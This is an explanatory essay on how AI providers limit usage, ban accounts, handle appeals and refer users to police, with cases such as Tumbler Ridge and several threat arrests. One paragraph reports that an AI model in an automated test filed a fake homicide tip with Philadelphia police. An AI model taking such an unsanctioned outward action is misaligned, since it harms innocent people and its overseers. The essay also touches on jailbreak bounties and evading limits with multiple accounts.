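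Suppose each of the ten thousand lines about the sea takes 15 tokens and an operator pays $10 per million tokens. One list would cost $1.50, but a program that requested 1,000 such lists a day would cost the operator $1,500 daily. No content filter would flag the lists, because every line would be harmless.

Providers and operators can cap the length of a reply, limit how many requests a user sends per minute, and set a budget for total use. A user can get around a cap on reply length by asking for the next part. Twenty requests an hour can produce 6,000 tokens if each reply has 300, or three million if each has 150,000, so a budget in tokens or money controls cost better than a request limit. Agents need a budget for the entire task, since one instruction can lead to hundreds of further calls to the model.

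These limits have an advantage over classifiers because they don't depend on the user's motive. Someone who is bored, someone with a badly planned spreadsheet and someone trying to exhaust the service all reach the same cap. An honest user with a large job may have to wait or pay, but the provider doesn't have to accuse them of abuse. A determined abuser may open more accounts to get a larger allowance. Anthropic bans automated account creation and the use of multiple accounts to get around its restrictions.

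### Warnings, bans and appeals

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. This range matters because the evidence is often uncertain, and a temporary limit after a doubtful alarm does far less damage than a ban. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of proactive detection and user reports, so suspicions don't come only from programs.

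Anthropic published its enforcement figures in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The campaign site No AI Lockout repeats the January edition's appeals figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
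| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this doesn't show that eight times as many people were abusing Claude. One person may have created thousands of the banned accounts. The totals also combine bans for all violations of Anthropic's terms, including use from unsupported countries, without separating out those for jailbreaking or excessive use.

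The success rate of appeals also doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because people who ran automated accounts may never appeal, some wrongly banned users may give up, and an appeal may concern a ban from an earlier period. Even so, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, so mistakes probably affected many people. The higher success rate in 2026 suggests that either its bans became less accurate or its reviews became more generous.

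Users can appeal a ban by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team can then investigate, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. Users on individual plans can also still export their data or delete the account. No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence", and wants every appeal to get a real review and a real reason. But a detailed explanation would also teach abusers what triggered the ban. Telling users which rule they allegedly broke would reveal much less than telling them which words triggered it.

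### The privacy objection

People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and may not expect a stranger to read what they wrote. In the base-rate example, if staff opened all 5,095 flagged conversations, about 5,000 would be from people who had done nothing wrong. Checking whole conversations and accounts can reduce these false flags, but it requires the provider to keep and search more private material.

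A provider can look for patterns without having people read individual conversations. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations without identifying details. It then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Analysts see descriptions of the remaining groups, which can reveal, for example, that many accounts are producing nearly identical spam, even if each conversation looks acceptable by itself.

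This answers part of the objection. The language model still processes the private text and may leave in a detail that identifies someone. Discarding small groups protects privacy but makes abuse harder to detect, because a lone user with an unusual plan may not belong to any large group. To ban anyone, a provider has to connect the suspicious pattern to particular accounts, and the analysis is then no longer anonymous. Such analysis is therefore better for finding kinds of abuse than for deciding whether a particular user is guilty.

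### Testers and researchers

Security researchers trigger these systems because their ordinary work resembles an attack. Anthropic allows people to test computer systems that they own or have permission to test, but its classifiers may block the work anyway. Its Cyber Verification Program, which isn't available on the free plan, lets approved users work with fewer blocks. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for its newest models under the program (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

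Applicants who want the cyber safeguards adjusted must verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls in place. Independent researchers can apply only for the "Defense" level, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* excludes activities that are almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware, from adjustment through the ordinary application.

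Users may also have to give up some privacy to get an exemption. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form states that organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data are not currently eligible. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* states that the programming tool can't honour users' usual data-retention settings for requests to models with the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic has a reason to want records of what people do with fewer safeguards, but a researcher may have promised a client that nobody else will keep the details of an unfixed flaw.

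In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the programme with banks' customer checks, which verify identity, establish what normal activity looks like and examine risky customers more closely. The comparison fits the identity check, but the classifier would flag a security researcher's normal activity as abnormal in anyone else. A provider could judge the researcher's requests more accurately by taking their authorised project into account than by comparing them with the average user.

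Permission to do security work doesn't include permission to jailbreak the model. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers that permission by recruiting them through a bounty scheme run with the security company HackerOne. An outside academic who sends hundreds of contrived requests without permission may be doing useful research, but a program that checks for patterns across an account can't distinguish that activity from persistent abuse.

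## When do providers report a user?

Users who break a provider's rules usually risk losing their account rather than being reported to the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes how the company handles threats of violence, OpenAI handles most enforcement directly with the user, even when it bans someone for violence. In a small number of cases, the provider also makes a referral, meaning it passes the user's data to the police or another authority.

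Referrals are easy to confuse with three other kinds of reporting.

| Kind of report | Who decides | Threshold | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral of a user to the police | The provider's staff | The provider's own standard | A quarterly total from OpenAI, no total from Anthropic |
| Report of child sexual abuse material | The provider, under a legal duty | Apparent abuse material | Half-yearly totals |
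| Public report on misuse | The provider | None fixed | Selected cases |
| Report to the provider by a user or researcher | Whoever finds the problem | None fixed | Whatever the finder or the provider publishes |

### Reports that the law requires

US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that reviews them and sends them to the police. OpenAI says a report may identify the user and the victim and include the material itself.

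OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025. ChatGPT has far more users, so the gap doesn't show that abuse is more common there. A provider may report one user several times, so neither total is the number of offenders.

Providers can meet this duty partly because they can often recognise the material without knowing why the user has it. Anthropic compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and uses a classifier to find new ones. It also reports grooming, trafficking and imminent risks to a child, which take more interpretation to identify.

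OpenAI has added a milder response for people who try to obtain or generate such material. ChatGPT removes the conversation, shows a warning and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, according to Kumari in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. After repeated violations, OpenAI can close the account and report the user to the police.

### Public reports and reports to the provider

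Providers also publish accounts of how people have misused their models. In February 2026, OpenAI described banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). The company chooses which cases to include, so these reports show what kinds of misuse occur but not how often. They mostly concern organised groups, and an individual who asks a model for ten thousand lines of text is unlikely to appear in one.

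Users and researchers can also report problems to the provider, directly, as Nasr and colleagues did when they reported the endless repetition problem, or through a bounty scheme like Anthropic's. Reporting a jailbreak helps the provider fix it, but Anthropic still requires permission before anyone attempts one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about referrals

At OpenAI, trained staff read flagged conversations in context and send the most serious ones for deeper investigation. The company says it notifies the police when conversations "indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user does not have to mention a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls, according to HeadTopics'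 *Southport Inquiry*.

Anthropic's published wording is broader, because the harm doesn't have to be imminent and can be to property alone. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that, under the privacy policy that took effect on 10 September 2026, Anthropic may share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

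OpenAI describes when it does notify the police, while Anthropic describes when it may. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic's policies don't explain who makes the decision, how quickly, or at what threshold. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in the cases he discusses.

The privacy policy also allows disclosure on other grounds. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists complying with the law, addressing fraud or other illegal activity, and enforcing Anthropic's terms or protecting its rights and safety. Read literally, the last could cover a user who only tried to jailbreak Claude, since the terms forbid it. The policy would permit disclosure in that case but not require it, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has used it this way.

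Anthropic applies a stricter rule when a government asks for data. It requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless it believes there is an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death". Some news reports have applied this rule to Anthropic's own referrals, but no government had asked for data in those cases.

### What the totals leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, or a total for any earlier quarter. Without these, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 200 is high or low, or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

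Anthropic's report on government requests lists no emergency requests from authorities for the second half of 2025. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* noted, the report doesn't count referrals that the company makes on its own initiative, so the figure doesn't show how many of those Anthropic made.

OpenAI's totals suggest how much such a report can leave out. The company received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter. It made 200 referrals in the following quarter, about 14 times that rate.

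### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, including five students at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier and banned it without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to a Canadian minister why the company had not referred the shooter's account. An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had considered whether to refer it, but the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used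 a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. The province accuses them of negligence, supplying a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and an order requiring changes to prevent another such attack.

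The complaint and the letter agree that OpenAI flagged the account, had people review it and banned it, but didn't report it to anyone. They differ over what the reviewers concluded. The province alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leaders declined because the case didn't meet a higher threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Both accounts could be true if the reviewers thought the danger was real and their superiors thought it wasn't imminent. OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but an apology doesn't establish legal liability.

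The province also claims that one call to the police could have prevented the attack. This is harder to prove than the failure to call. The police would have needed enough evidence to act, and whatever they did would have had to stay effective for eight months. The chats might settle part of the question, but British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to show them to provincial officials. OpenAI did give them to the police after the shooting.

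The complaint also criticises the Model Spec for telling ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". That default doesn't cover what staff should do once a classifier has flagged an account. A provider can let its model give users the benefit of the doubt and still have people investigate patterns the model overlooked.

### Poison and bioweapon questions

In July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report the users to the authorities,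 and no law required it to.

OpenAI could have reported the users to the police. *Risky Business*, an article from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, listed contacting the police in extreme cases among OpenAI's biology safeguards. But a question about a poison may not meet a standard of imminent and credible risk if the user names no victim and shows no sign of preparing anything. Some of the users may have been students, novelists or people testing the model. A provider might reasonably accept weaker evidence for a weapon that could kill thousands than for a threat to punch someone, but OpenAI hasn't published a separate standard for such weapons.

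### Threats that Anthropic referred

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. A message the next day mentioned a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages and the company's human reviewers reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and court records list a felony charge dated 30 September for a written threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism.

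The sheriff said the Florida woman told investigators she used Claude as a diary. She denied any intention to attack, according to the Polish RMF24 news report *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. A charge isn't a finding of guilt, and the messages alone don't show what she meant to do.

The case may also require a court to decide whether typing a threat to a program counts as sending it, even if the writer thought nobody would see it. Florida's law covers threats sent in any way that lets another person view them. A paper diary normally has no other reader, but Anthropic employs people to read flagged chats.

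Six weeks earlier, a man in San Francisco had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned the account and told the police four days later. The man told *The San Francisco Standard* he had been joking. As of 4 September, he had not been arrested or charged.

Threats in chats can also lead to a conviction. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he used ChatGPT in March to discuss killing his former girlfriend. According to Tom's Hardware, he pleaded guilty in August to charges including written threats to kill and received eight years' probation. The plea establishes that he made criminal threats, but not whether he would have carried them out.

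### Fiction, testing, venting and intent

A user who types "I'm going to kill him on Friday" could be writing a novel, testing the model for research, venting after an argument or planning a murder. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* argues that neither a program nor a person can reliably guess whether a user is planning a murder or writing a murder mystery.

Contrived requests make the problem worse, because users often invent serious consequences for a refusal. For example, the man who wants a forecast from the airline's assistant might replace his balloon story with a claim that he will shoot a hostage unless he gets it. He invented the hostage to pressure the assistant, but a reviewer sees what looks like a threat to kill someone, and has more reason to call the police if the story is convincing.

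A reviewer can look for several kinds of evidence beyond the sentence itself:

- **The target.** A novelist can invent a victim and a town. A real person's address or working hours are harder to explain, although journalists and biographers also write about real people.
- **Preparation outside the chat.** Claims to have bought a weapon or visited a place make a threat more worrying. The reviewer usually can't check them, and fiction may contain them too.
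- **The detail requested.** A story may need a frightened character and a believable plot, but it rarely needs an exact dose or a method that works. Repeated requests for practical detail count against the fictional explanation.
- **The reaction to a refusal.** A writer may accept a vaguer scene and continue with the plot. A tester may repeat the attempt with small changes in wording or switch to an unrelated forbidden subject.
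- **The rest of the account.** Earlier chapters support a claim to be writing a novel, and a record of authorised testing supports a claim to be a researcher. Months of anger at one person point the other way.

These clues are reasonable, but they are not a validated test. Someone planning an attack can write a few chapters as cover, and a harmless user may have no previous chats. As the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case shows, a reviewer who doesn't know that two accounts belong to one person sees only part of the pattern. OpenAI's reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time, but the company hasn't published how often they are right.

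Police also need context. A farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. Investigators accused him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and, according to Rijo, argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators couldn't see whether ChatGPT had suggested a story or encouraged him to go further. Including the replies in a referral discloses more private material, but it also gives an innocent user a better chance of being understood.

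Tests can produce false reports even without a human reviewer. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models filed a fake homicide tip with the Philadelphia police during an automated test, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later. The tip came from an agent with access to the outside world rather than from a decision by Anthropic to refer a user, so better training for reviewers would not have prevented it.

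### The cost of each mistake

If a provider fails to refer a real attacker, people may die. If it refers a harmless person who has only written a story or lost his temper, armed officers may arrive at his home, and he may face a charge, lose his job or stop confiding in anyone.

These costs imply a threshold. Let p be the probability that a user is dangerous, B the good that comes from referring a dangerous user, and C the harm that comes from referring a harmless one. A referral does more good than harm on average if

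p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C).

If B is 99 times as large as C, the threshold is 1%. If a provider reported users who each had a 1% chance of being dangerous, it would send the police to 99 harmless people for every dangerous one. If the police could prevent only half of the attacks they heard about, B would be half as large and the threshold would rise to about 2%.

The calculation helps explain why people who agree on the facts can disagree about a referral. Someone thinking of Tumbler Ridge will give B a very high value and accept many mistaken visits. Someone thinking of the diary may include in C the effect on people who read about the arrest and decide not to tell a chatbot about violent thoughts. C also rises with the number of referrals, because officers spending time on weak tips have less time for strong ones.

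Providers have options between doing nothing and calling the police. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat with a user who kept fixating on hurting someone. OpenAI can also notify the parents of a teenager whose linked account breaks its rules on violent threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. These steps do less damage than a police report if the user is harmless, but they would not stop a determined adult.

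### Has anyone been reported for an unreasonable request?

No provider is publicly known to have reported someone to the police merely for a burdensome or contrived request. The known referrals were based on apparent threats or plans to hurt people. Providers publish very little about their referrals, so there may be cases that are not publicly known.

In the closest case, a South Korean man in his 40s who was angry at Claude's answers wrote on 24 November 2026 that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives as cargo. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. The police used his IP address to find his home near Seoul.

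Officers searched his apartment on 2 December, with a special forces unit standing by, and found no explosives. He told them he had been swearing at the AI as a joke, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). The police decided he posed no danger. They had not formally booked him but were still considering whether a threat made only to a chatbot could be a crime.

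His frustration was ordinary, and Anthropic's rule on cruelty to its models explicitly allows for it. His threat against a real building where people work led to the referral. A user who swears at Claude for stopping at line 700 has given Anthropic no comparable reason to report him. Someone who writes contrived requests risks being reported if he adds a realistic threat to make his story more persuasive, because the reviewer may not recognise it as part of the story.

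### Should providers have a duty to report?

OpenAI had already found the Tumbler Ridge account, read the chats and judged them serious enough for a ban. Supporters of a legal duty argue that a company in this position shouldn't be free to keep a clear threat to itself. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article published by the University of Minnesota's law journals, proposes that the law require providers to report such threats and that an independent panel of experts review difficult cases. A common rule would also make the chance of a warning depend less on which chatbot an attacker used.

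The article concedes that a mandatory law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent. The duty would apply most firmly to explicit threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic already report in at least some cases, so the independent panel might make more difference than the duty. The panel could also take the decision away from a company worried about its reputation and lawsuits, though more people would then read private chats.

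The duty to report child abuse images is an imperfect model for a duty to report threats, because an image can be illegal whatever the user meant by it, while a paragraph about a shooting may be a crime, a confession or part of a novel. If the law punished providers for missing a threat but never for reporting a harmless user, they would have good reason to report anything doubtful. Contrived requests would probably be a large share of those cases.

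Privacy is a further objection. A duty that covered only threats a provider already knew about might encourage it to look less carefully. Requiring it to search for threats would avoid this, but it would mean screening everyone's conversations on the state's behalf. People might then stop discussing violent fantasies, abusive partners or frightening political events with an assistant, including people a calm answer would have helped. Those with the most to hide could switch to a model running on their own computer, where no provider sees the chats.

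Lawsuits may create something like a duty to report users before any legislature does. If British Columbia wins, providers will have a strong financial reason to report more users. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* suggests that the company broadened its wording because it feared such liability before selling shares to the public. This motive is the writer's guess, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

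Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, has called for transparency rules. Such rules could require a provider to publish its standard for referring users and the number it refers, without dictating whom it must report. They would help both sides of the dispute, because companies hold most of the evidence needed to judge a duty to report.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work. It hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figures would be how many referrals led the police to a real danger, how many led them to someone harmless, and how many attackers the company had flagged but not referred. A provider would need the police to tell it the first two figures, and it can count the third only after an attack.
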